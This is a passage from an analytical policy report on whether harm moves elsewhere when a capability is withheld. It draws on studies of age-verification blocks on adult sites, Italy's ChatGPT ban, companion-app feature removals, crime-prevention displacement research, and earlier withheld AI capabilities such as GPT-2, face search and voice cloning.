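For a breakdown of what people did, Brown and colleagues concentrated on the 25 most used adult sites. They classed a site as compliant if it blocked visitors or checked their age. For every 100 hours that people had spent on these 25 sites before the restrictions, the result was roughly:

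| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| It was already going to noncompliant sites | 50 |
| It stayed on compliant sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| It moved from compliant to noncompliant sites | 10 |
| It disappeared from adult sites | 10 |

These figures can be used in the formula for displaced harm if hours are a proxy for harm. The compliant sites accounted for half of all hours, so s = 0.5. The restrictions stopped 20 of their 50 hours, so b = 0.4. Half of the stopped hours moved elsewhere, so d = 0.5. If an hour on a noncompliant site does as much harm as an hour on Pornhub, r = 1. Total harm then falls by 0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 1), or 10%. It would fall by 15% if a moved hour did half as much harm, and it would rise only if a moved hour did more than twice as much.

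Displacement explains little of why the fall was so small. Of the 90 hours that remained, only ten had moved to other sites. Fifty were on sites that never restricted anything, and 30 continued because people circumvented the restrictions. Brown and colleagues discuss having a phone or computer confirm its owner's age to every site instead. This would make VPNs less useful but would not stop anyone from switching to a noncompliant site. If the 30 hours of circumvention then split evenly between moving and stopping, as the other 20 affected hours did, the total fall would be 25%. If all 30 moved, it would remain 10%.

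Unlike Pornhub's restrictions, an AI developer's decision to withhold a function everywhere can't be bypassed with a VPN. In that case b is close to 1, and the result depends on how many would-be VPN users look for another provider instead.

The study also shows that a company's own figures can be misleading. Pornhub determines visitors' locations from their internet addresses, so it would have counted most of the VPN users as visitors from other places, and traffic from the blocked states would have seemed to vanish. In Comscore's data, time on Pornhub in those states fell by 54%, while time on all adult sites fell by only 8%.

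### How far to trust the 10%

Brown and colleagues examined the common worry that restrictions drive people from a large, fairly careful site to small and much worse ones. In data covering more than 200,000 adult sites, they found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25. Nearly all the time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already familiar and had not changed.

The figure for VPNs is an inference, because Comscore doesn't record whether a device is using one. The researchers assumed that people who still spent time on a blocked site had got round the block. Some may only have looked at the page announcing the block, but they would presumably have stopped visiting once they knew about it, and the remaining time on Pornhub did not dwindle in this way.

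Comscore also does not record private browsing, which many people presumably use for pornography. This would distort the result if the restrictions had made people browse privately more often. But private browsing does not bypass a state's block, and the researchers found no increase in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that appeals to people who care about privacy. The panel also overrepresents computers, which make up 87% of its devices, whereas most people watch pornography on their phones.

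Some of the ten lost hours may have gone to pornography on social media, which the study does not count as adult sites. The estimates for TikTok, Reddit and X are imprecise, but together these platforms account for less than half of the lost time.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns minors, whom the laws were meant to protect. Comscore has no data on devices that belong to them, and the indirect evidence conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave similarly. But use fell more on computers in households with children than on those in other households, which could mean that children who shared the family computer were giving up.

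### What search data can and cannot show

Before this study, most of the evidence came from Google searches. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared each state that passed an age-verification law with a "synthetic" version of it, built from the search data of states that had not. Three months after the laws, searches for the largest compliant site were down 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site were up 48.1% and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. Many reasonable variations of the analysis gave similar results.

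The first two percentages, like those for the macro block, are measured from different baselines, so their similar size does not mean that nearly everyone switched. In Brown and colleagues' data, devices in the affected states had averaged 1.40 minutes a week on Pornhub and 0.97 on XVideos. Even if time had followed searches exactly, a 51% fall on Pornhub would have removed 0.71 minutes and a 48.1% rise on XVideos would have added 0.47. The gain at XVideos would have offset only about two thirds of the loss at Pornhub.

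Google's figures don't provide the starting numbers, because they give a search's relative popularity instead of a count. They also place people by internet address, so a Texan who uses a VPN to search for Pornhub may count as a Californian, which makes the fall in Texas look larger than it was. People who open the site from a bookmark don't search for it, and people who already have a VPN don't need to look for one. The 23.6% rise in VPN searches therefore doesn't measure how many people got around the restrictions.

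Lang and colleagues checked searches against estimates of actual visits between 2020 and 2025 and found that the two rose and fell together, so searches are a reasonable guide to the direction of a change. They thought total consumption had probably fallen, and the browsing data confirm it.

### When Pornhub deleted most of its videos

An earlier decision by Pornhub is closer to an AI developer withholding a capability, because no law required it, though Pornhub was under pressure from other companies. In December 2020, *The New York Times* reported allegations that the site hosted videos of children and of people who had not consented. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for its owner, then called MindGeek. Pornhub responded by removing every video from uploaders whose identity it had not verified. Within days, its library shrank from 13.8 million videos to 2.9 million.

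Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, tracked daily traffic to Pornhub and its competitors. Pornhub's traffic fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, visits rose by 10% at large rivals and by 55% at less regulated "fringe" sites, many of which carry pirated videos or malicious software.

The percentages make the fringe sites look more important than they were, because those sites started small. In an earlier presentation of the work, with somewhat different estimates, Madio and colleagues reported that MindGeek's sites lost 25 to 28 million daily visits, while the fringe sites gained 6 to 7 million and the large rivals gained 27 to 43 million. The gains add up to more than the loss, so displacement can't explain all of them. The rivals grew by a little over 1% a week for months, so it is hard to be sure how much of that growth the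 deletion caused. Still, d may have been close to 1, much higher than after the state blocks.

Several differences could explain why the fringe gained here but not in Brown and colleagues' study. In 2020 Pornhub was still open but no longer had what many of its visitors wanted, so they went looking for particular kinds of video. More of the competitors' traffic began to come from search engines and link-collecting sites, which can lead people to unfamiliar sites. The state blocks, by contrast, removed access to a whole site, and the obvious response was to open the next best-known one. Brown and colleagues also stopped measuring after about two months, which might have been too soon to see a slow drift to the fringe. The studies also define the fringe differently. Madio and colleagues counted only the three largest competitors as mainstream, so some of their fringe sites could be in Brown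 and colleagues' top 25.

When an AI developer restricts access, people who want a general chatbot will probably try another well-known one. But people who want something the well-known chatbots refuse to do have a reason to search further, and may end up with a provider that has no safeguards.

However, Pornhub was mainly trying to reduce harm to the people in the videos, and visits are a poor measure of that. Large numbers of videos do not seem to have moved with the viewers, at least not to the two largest rivals. XVideos had about 9.75 million videos both before the deletion and six months after it, and the number on XNXX fell slightly. The study has no such counts for the fringe sites. A woman whose former partner had uploaded a video of her to Pornhub was probably better off once it was gone, even if everyone who might have watched it was now watching something else on XVideos, so for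 her r was well below 1. On the other hand, Pornhub deleted millions of videos to remove an unknown number of abusive ones, and its competitors made no comparable change.

After losing visitors, Pornhub sent more copyright complaints to have competitors' pages removed from search results. It presumably did this to protect its business, but the complaints show that a company can make its substitutes harder to find. Madio and colleagues also suggest that the extra traffic helped make XNXX large enough for the European Union to place it under stricter rules in 2024. If they are right, displacement helped bring a less careful provider under regulation more than three years after the deletion.

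### Italy's block on ChatGPT

There is much less evidence about AI services. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, and the service returned late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. It reported that the Italians' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered as people found ways round the block.

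The 50% figure refers to the daily chance that a programmer published a finished version of some software on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That chance fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or another organisation on their profile. Broader measures of these users' activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for other users.

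Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which does not repeat the finding. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and other people accepted a larger share of their suggested changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code they could not correct, or it may have distracted them. The researchers classed people as less experienced if they had opened their account in 2017 or later, which is at best a rough guide to experience.

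There is better evidence that some Italians tried to get round the block within a day or two. On the first working day, interest in VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale, which doesn't measure the share of all searches, then faded over the next three days. Over that week, use of Tor bridges, which hide a person's location and are hard for a website to detect, was about 9% higher than it would otherwise have been.

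None of this shows how many people returned to ChatGPT, switched to another tool or did without. GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, still worked in Italy, and many programmers could have relied on it. There may have been no overall effect because people got around the block, because they could easily switch to another tool, or because ChatGPT was of little use to most programmers at the time. The data also cover honest work, not misuse. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks. A block like this can therefore hold back an employee who follows the rules more than someone with no employer to worry about.

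### Companion apps that took features away

Several companies have removed features from AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. In early 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats this as a natural experiment, because the change was abrupt and the rest of the app stayed available. Users felt that their companion had become someone else. After the change, their Reddit posts were sadder and contained more signs of poor mental health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that this reaction was stronger than the backlash when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. In a related survey, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than the death of a pet.

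Character.AI, where people chat with millions of characters created by other users, came under legal and political pressure after a 14-year-old user killed himself. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by late November. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes its enforcement of age limits as weak. Minors could try to stay by lying about their age, much as people use a VPN to reach Pornhub, but no one seems to have published a count of how many minors did so.

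*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study of such changes, measured users' distress in 30 cases from 19 platforms, including Replika and Character.AI. It compared the language of Reddit posts before and after each change. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as a change took effect. The increases tended to be larger when the company removed the features the relationship depended on, and when it gave users little help with the transition.

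These results probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Except where users had lost their companion entirely, the researchers included a case only if there was already evidence of a negative reaction. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are also likely to be more attached to it than most users, and a sad post doesn't establish that someone has a clinical condition. But the study identifies harm caused by the restriction itself, which the formula for displaced harm omits. The formula counts only the harm that a restriction prevents and the harm that moves elsewhere.

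Some users moved to other services. Do and colleagues cite a survey of 58 people who used the companion app Soulmate around the time it shut down, many of whom tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, identifies missing features and migration between apps as a distinct topic, with posts in forums including ReplikaRefuge and SoulmateAI. In one example, a user lists the advantages of a rival app, Paradot, over Replika. This evidence shows that displacement happens, but it isn't enough to estimate d. Researchers would need to follow everyone who lost the feature, including those who stopped without posting about it.

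For companion apps, r is just as uncertain. A 15-year-old who leaves Character.AI may see more of his friends, or he may find an app with no age limit and no response to talk of suicide. He may also lose something that helped him. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion apps, some users accepted a ban on sexual content for minors but objected to also losing a source of comfort. They wanted time to adjust and something to turn to instead.

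Notice can make such a loss easier to bear. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people warned that an AI interaction would end felt the loss less than people whose interaction ended suddenly. But notice also gives misusers time to prepare, as it did before Microsoft's macro block. A developer should therefore warn users who depend on a feature, but has good reason not to warn those who use it for fraud. If both groups use the same feature, the developer has to decide whether to give notice at all.

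Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and says the platform will close if nobody makes a suitable offer. The bankruptcy should not be read as the result of excluding minors. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was still losing a great deal of money after making its product worse for users. If the platform closes, adults will also lose their companions and will have the same reasons as minors to look for another app.

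### From ordinary users to wrongdoers

The people in these studies mostly wanted entertainment, company or help with their work. Fraudsters have money at stake, so they should be more willing to spend an afternoon finding another tool. The criminal groups that Proofpoint tracked after the macro block fit this expectation.

The Pornhub study's breakdown into 50, 30, 10 and 10 hours mainly describes people with a strong habit, because Brown and colleagues measured hours rather than people, and a few heavy users account for most of the hours. Two thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. Among those that did, the heaviest third spent an average of 37 minutes a week there and accounted for about 95% of the total time. Some of the time continued through a VPN, and some had already been going to other sites. Yet half of the rest disappeared, although a free and very similar site was one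 click away.

Few people who misuse AI have such a convenient alternative, because moving to an open-weight model takes work and an account with another company costs money. Brown and colleagues also note that people who used a VPN to watch Pornhub had little reason to fear punishment. These differences suggest that restrictions on AI could deter casual misusers at least as well as the state blocks deterred viewers, as long as no rival offers an equally easy product.

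But casual misusers may cause little of the harm. If professionals caused 80% of it and all moved to an equally good tool, while half of the casual misusers gave up, the harm previously done through the product would fall by only 10%. The assumption that half would give up is based on the Pornhub study, in which half of the stopped hours did not move elsewhere.

The studies also suggest that users' reluctance to switch gives defenders little extra time. Italians were searching for VPNs on the first working day after the block, and the fall in time on Pornhub levelled off after about a week. Substitution took months only when people had to search for something their usual site no longer had. Because users will quickly find an equivalent once one exists, a developer that wants a long time to prepare has to rely on rivals being slow to build it.

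Researchers could measure displacement between AI services the way Brown and colleagues measured it between websites. When a company withdraws a feature, researchers could track the devices of people who had used it and see where those people went. This would give a good estimate for ordinary customers, and perhaps for teenagers if their parents agreed. It would be much less useful for studying organised fraud, since few professional criminals are likely to agree to tracking software.

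## Displacement in crime prevention and public health

Criminologists can't track offenders directly, so for about fifty years they have used crime records, street observation and interviews to study what offenders do when someone blocks an opportunity. Most studies have found that much less crime moves nearby than critics of local crime prevention used to assume, but some of the exceptions resemble the AI case more closely than the typical study does.

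### Types of displacement and how to measure them

Researchers usually distinguish five types of displacement. If the residents of one street fit burglar alarms, a burglar who used to work there could:

- move to another street (place)
- come at an hour when people leave their alarms off (time)
- pick the houses that still have no alarm (target)
- learn to disable alarms (method)
- steal cars instead (offence)

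*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) also lists a change of offender as a form of displacement, as when a new dealer takes over an imprisoned dealer's street corner.

In these terms, a fraudster who replaces one voice-cloning service with another has changed his method, since he can go on phoning the same people. Most of the research, however, is about place. The usual design compares a treated area, a surrounding buffer into which crime might move, and a control area far enough away to be unaffected. These invented figures show how it works:

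| Area | Burglaries before | Expected afterwards | Actual burglaries afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Buffer | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| Control | 1,000 | – | 900 |

Burglary fell by 10% in the control area, so it would probably have fallen by 10% in the other two areas even without the alarms. The treated area had 30 fewer burglaries than expected and the buffer had 20 more. Two thirds of the burglaries prevented in the treated area therefore moved to the buffer (d in the formula for displaced harm is 0.67), and the net benefit was ten fewer burglaries. Without a control area, a researcher would have credited the alarms with preventing 40 burglaries and, seeing no change in the buffer, concluded that none had moved. If the buffer had recorded only 170 burglaries, ten fewer than expected, the result would have been a diffusion of benefits.

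The result also depends on the size of the buffer. A burglar with a car can easily leave a buffer two streets wide, while in a very large one the 20 extra burglaries would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Carvalho and Guerra point out that most studies cover only the immediate surroundings, although crime may be more likely to move farther away.

### What the reviews found

In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances of a crime, for example with locks or lighting, instead of trying to change the offender. Many of the evaluations allowed more than one check for displacement, so the review covers over 570 checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks them down by type:

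| Type | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The often-cited result in the bottom row, that diffusion is as common as displacement, holds only because of the checks on place. Across the other four types, 28% of checks found displacement and 17% found diffusion. Changes of method are the type most similar to switching AI providers, and displacement was also more common there, although this is based on only 49 checks.

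The 26% doesn't estimate d either, because a check counts the same whether one burglary moved or a hundred did. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. In 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. These studies also miss some displacement, because offenders may move to a district whose records the researchers can't obtain, or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

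Later reviews also found little displacement from place to place. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, covered 78 tests of concentrating police on the few places with the most crime. Crime fell noticeably in 62 of them, and surrounding areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, examined 17 systematic reviews of place-based crime prevention and concluded that it does not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. Some of the 17 reviews draw on the same experiments, so they are not independent. *Hot spots policing*, an overview of open questions in the field, reports that there is still little evidence about movement over longer distances or about other types of displacement.

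### The Jersey City study

Most evaluations check for displacement as an afterthought. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, designed to detect it. Police cracked down on two small areas, one known for prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. The researchers chose areas with surroundings that crime could move into, marked two buffer zones around each, and asked the police not to give those zones extra attention. Trained observers recorded what they saw on single blocks in more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes each.

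In the first month, observed prostitution fell by almost 70% in the prostitution target area, and observed drug activity fell by 55% in the drug target area. Neither moved into the buffers. After the researchers allowed for citywide trends, prostitution in the buffers had also fallen, by 38% to 64% depending on the buffer and the period. Drug activity in the buffers fell too, but there had been so little of it that the falls were not statistically significant.

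Interviews with 98 people arrested in the two target areas help explain why so few had moved. Most offenders lived close by and felt comfortable there. A dealer who tried to sell in another neighbourhood risked violence from the dealers already there. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one said. Only three prostitutes and six of the people arrested at the drug site reported moving.

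Offenders also didn't know where the crackdown ended, so some may have avoided nearby streets that had no extra police. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* had earlier identified this kind of uncertainty as one of two sources of diffusion. The other is that offenders overestimate how far the rewards of a crime have fallen relative to the effort.

Weisburd and colleagues had no control areas and relied on citywide calls to the police instead. Their interviews would tend to miss anyone who had left before the police could make an arrest. Some prostitutes began arranging meetings with clients in advance, which an observer on the street could not see, so part of the 70% fall probably came from this change of method. The researchers argue that the change is still an improvement, because there is less disorder on the street and probably less prostitution overall.

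The police also took people off the streets, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders and tried to keep them in jail before trial. Some of the decline in the buffers may be due to the absence of people who had also been active there. Withdrawing an AI function doesn't remove the people who wanted to misuse it, so they can all still look for another.

### When more of the crime moves

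A small study can easily miss displacement that is spread thinly across many places. If a patrol prevents five burglaries on one street and ten neighbouring streets have an average of half an extra burglary each, the total is unchanged, but none of the ten looks unusual. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, ran an experiment large enough to look for this. They randomly assigned 1,919 streets in Bogotá, Colombia, to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Their estimates suggest that crime fell modestly on the treated streets but moved to nearby streets, and they could rule out a total reduction of more than 2%.

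This result seriously challenges the consensus, but the evidence for displacement is not very strong. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024), a statistical methods paper that reanalyses the experiment, notes that the original estimate was only marginally significant for property crime and not significant for violent crime. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive may be more likely to move than crimes of passion.

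Police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, seem to have worked better. Carvalho and Guerra studied 3,423 of them and estimated that an average roadblock reduced violent crime in its area by 35%. Crime rose by 6% immediately after the police left, but a lasting deterrent effect two or three days later made up for this. They found no movement of crime to blocks within 1.5 km. They think it helped that the roadblocks were easy to see but hard to predict, so an offender could not tell which streets would be safe.

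Italian banks offer a closer parallel to an AI company that restricts its own product. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2021), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, analysed a decade of robberies and found that hiring a guard reduced a bank's risk of robbery by 35% to 40%. Over half of that reduction reappeared as robberies at nearby banks without guards. If a bank would have suffered 100 robberies over many years without a guard, hiring one would avoid 35 to 40 of them, but its neighbours would suffer about 20 more, so the total would fall by less than 20. The bank's own records would show only the drop of 35 to 40. The paper concludes that society might gain from requiring guards in cities with many banks and from restricting them in rural areas with few.

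### Metal detectors and terrorism

Terrorists are more determined than most bank robbers. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged this the most successful of the four antiterrorism policies they studied, ahead of better security for US embassies, tougher laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to examine how attacks other than hijackings changed after airports installed metal detectors. Its statistical model allowed the number of attacks of each kind to depend on recent numbers of every other kind, and to shift when a new policy began. After the detectors arrived, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. Incidents involving diplomats also fell, so the policy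 seems to have produced both displacement and some diffusion of benefits.

The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-for-one switch from hijacking to other attacks that need complicated planning, such as kidnapping. If so, d was about 1, and the change in total harm depended on r, the harm of the new attacks relative to the hijackings they replaced. A hijacking endangers more people than a kidnapping, but an assassination is meant to kill, so a count of attacks doesn't show whether people were safer.

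This evidence is weaker than the evidence on street crime, because there was no control group and other events of the 1970s may explain part of the change. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review reports that there is almost no high-quality research on counterterrorism, and treats the switch to other attacks as a possibility. Even so, the case shows that whether a measure is judged to work depends heavily on what researchers count. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime policies, calls airport screening "Promising" because it reduces hijackings, a standard screening would meet even if every prevented hijacking had become a kidnapping.

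### Domestic gas and suicide

The best-known example of weak displacement comes from public health. During the 1960s and 1970s, the gas supplied to British homes became non-toxic as the industry changed its source, and the suicide rate in England and Wales fell. If everyone who could no longer use gas had turned to another method, the total would not have changed. Criminologists therefore cited the decline as evidence that removing an opportunity can prevent an act altogether.

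The benefit seemed smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands, where domestic gas also became non-toxic. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, investigated whether people there had switched to other methods. They concluded that suicides by other methods had risen at the same time for unrelated reasons, which hid the benefit of the safer gas.

That may be right, but displacement would also appear in the national figures as a rise in other methods. It would help to know whether the rise began before the gas changed, and whether it occurred in the age groups where gas suicides fell. The decline in England and Wales may also have had other causes, since suicide rates depend on things such as the economy and medical care. But if displacement had been complete, one of these other causes would have had to produce the whole decline just as the gas was becoming safe.

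The most likely reason for weak displacement is that suicidal crises often pass. Someone who survives one because lethal means are no longer nearby may never be at such risk again.

### What makes displacement partial or complete

The gas case and the metal detectors differ most in how long the motive lasted. Terrorists had a political aim that survived the failure of any one plan. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals and people who need money for drugs to look for new opportunities, while opportunists and people acting on emotion are more likely to stop. But financial motives don't always lead to displacement. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, fraud fell greatly and researchers found no sign that it had moved to other crimes. After street closures and intensive policing at a prostitution market in London, many of the women, who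 had taken up the trade because it was an easy way to make money, gave it up.

Displacement is also more likely when the nearest alternative involves similar effort, risk and skill. A gang that can rob one bank can rob the next with the same weapons and much the same plan. A Jersey City dealer could walk to another drug market in minutes but might have had to fight to sell there, so distance alone is a poor measure of how hard it is to move. Offenders also have to know an alternative exists. In one of the Center's examples, the authorities close a shop known for selling alcohol to minors. Teenagers are unlikely to go to another shop, because most will refuse them and they may not know which ones won't.

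How much offenders can see of a security measure affects whether they move elsewhere or give up. Robbers who see a guard at the door know to try another bank, whereas hidden LoJack transmitters made it riskier to steal any car in the city. The Fortaleza roadblocks were visible, but their timing and location were unpredictable enough to discourage offenders elsewhere. At the other extreme from LoJack, Microsoft announced in advance exactly what its block on macros would cover.

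### How far this applies to AI

Several obstacles that kept offenders in one place don't exist for AI. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model for free, without having to travel or avoid a rival gang. Each dealer in Jersey City had to find out on his own where else to sell, but someone who finds a permissive model can tell thousands of people in one forum post. Restrictions on AI also tend to be easy to notice. This suggests that d is higher for AI than for most street crime, and that the reviews of policing are too optimistic a guide.

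Finding another model is only one step in most harmful acts. A fraudster who clones voices also needs a recording of the relative, the victim's phone number, a convincing story and a way to collect the money. Lack of skill can also be an obstacle for people who relied on the withheld capability to make up for it. A novice who relied on a strong model to write malware may fail with a weaker one, while an expert may lose only a few days.

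But the effort that a crime requires can also make displacement more likely. A gang that already has phone numbers, a script and bank accounts has good reason to replace the one missing part. If another company offers an equally good product, the gang is in much the same position as the Italian bank robbers. For an organised group with a long-term aim, the metal detector case is probably a better comparison.

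The gas case is the closest match for impulsive misuse, such as a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate. The comparison is imperfect because the safer gas replaced the old supply in every home, so nobody could get the toxic kind by changing suppliers. A restriction by a single AI developer is more like a guard at one bank, since people can try another developer.

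## Earlier cases of withheld text, face search, voice and image generation

AI developers have withheld capabilities since at least 2011, long enough to see who supplied the same capabilities next and what harm followed. In each of the four best-known cases, another supplier eventually offered the capability, with a delay ranging from none to about six years.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 could continue any passage of text, such as the opening of a news story, in fluent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only the smallest of four versions, which ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate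 abuse on social media. A Cornell University study cited by OpenAI gave this fear some support. In the study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had helped to select the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might.

OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. By August, OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs by the end of August.

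*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the Brown students replicated GPT-2 without previous experience of language models. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. On most of the usual test texts, their model predicted words about as well as GPT-2. A full-size model was freely available about six months after OpenAI's announcement and two months before OpenAI released its own.

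To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly while the press was covering the model, but they seemed to know little about machine learning. When it published the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This method reveals little about skilled groups, such as intelligence agencies, that don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

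OpenAI found no misuse of the smaller versions or of the students' copy, so there was probably little misuse for the delay to prevent. Solaiman and colleagues observed that it was still hard to make GPT-2 write convincing messages consistently without a person checking them, so a spammer had little to gain from it. However, OpenAI's evidence doesn't cover what people did with the full model after its release.

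The delay also gave defenders nine months to prepare, with modest results. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but in August it had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more, so the detector was not good enough to use alone. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argues in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI had partly met this need in May by publishing sample texts from all four sizes of the model.

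OpenAI's reasons for the final release are an early example of a creeping baseline. The Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest as a reason to publish the full model, but it had published the 774-million version less than three months earlier. The full model's lead over the 355-million version, released in May, was more than four times the gap OpenAI cited.

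### Face search

A face search engine uses a photo of a stranger to find other pictures of that person online, often next to a name. Google had built one by 2011, when Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, said it was the only technology the company had built and then decided to hold back. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter and the author of *Your Face Belongs to Us*, discussed this history in an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2023). Facebook had been working on face recognition since at least 2010. According to a review of Hill's book by SiliconANGLE (2023), the company was able to wait until somebody else went first. Facebook shut its projects down in 2021 but kept the code, so it could start them again.

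Clearview AI, a start-up founded in 2017, was the first to release a face search engine, which it sold mainly to police forces. In an interview with the digital rights group EFF, Hill explains that Clearview copied photos from the public internet, including Facebook and Instagram. Its database held 3 billion faces when she first wrote about the company in January 2020 and later grew to 30 billion. Facebook users' public photos thus helped Clearview build the kind of search engine that Facebook had withheld.

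Clearview was not open to the general public, but the website PimEyes was. Its rules allow people to search only for themselves or for someone who has consented, but Michigan Public (2023) reports that nothing stops them from searching for anyone else. The owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, defends the service by saying that people are not as terrible as we sometimes imagine. PimEyes withholds its service from 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, for fear that their governments would use it to find protesters.

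The harm from face search is known only from individual cases, since stalkers don't report their searches and the police don't always disclose how they identified a suspect. People on the forum 4chan have used PimEyes to stalk women. Hill reported on a man in Georgia who spent nearly a week in jail because the police in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, had relied on a false match from Clearview.

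Courts and regulators later restricted Clearview. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 for building an illegal database. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called that decision unlawful. Neither measure applied to PimEyes, so anyone with a browser could still use it to look up a stranger's face.

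About six years passed between Schmidt's remark and the founding of Clearview, a much longer delay than OpenAI achieved with GPT-2. Legislators did little with that time. The American lawsuit relied on an Illinois privacy law from 2008, which was already in force when Google made its decision. Still, the refusals may also have limited how many people use face search. A face search on Google's ordinary search page would have reached billions of people, while people can use PimEyes only if they have heard of it. Most people have presumably never looked up a stranger's face, although they could.

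### Cloned voices

Smaller companies were already selling voice cloning when large ones held it back. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording, but did not release it. Meta announced a similar model, Voicebox, that June and withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024. But the start-up ElevenLabs had opened a cloning service to the public in January 2023, the same month Microsoft described VALL-E. Programmers were soon sharing free tools too, including unofficial versions of VALL-E built from Microsoft's paper.

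By the time OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a political consultant had already used a clone of Joe Biden's voice in automated calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The three companies' caution had at most kept a better-known or more convincing version of voice cloning off the market.

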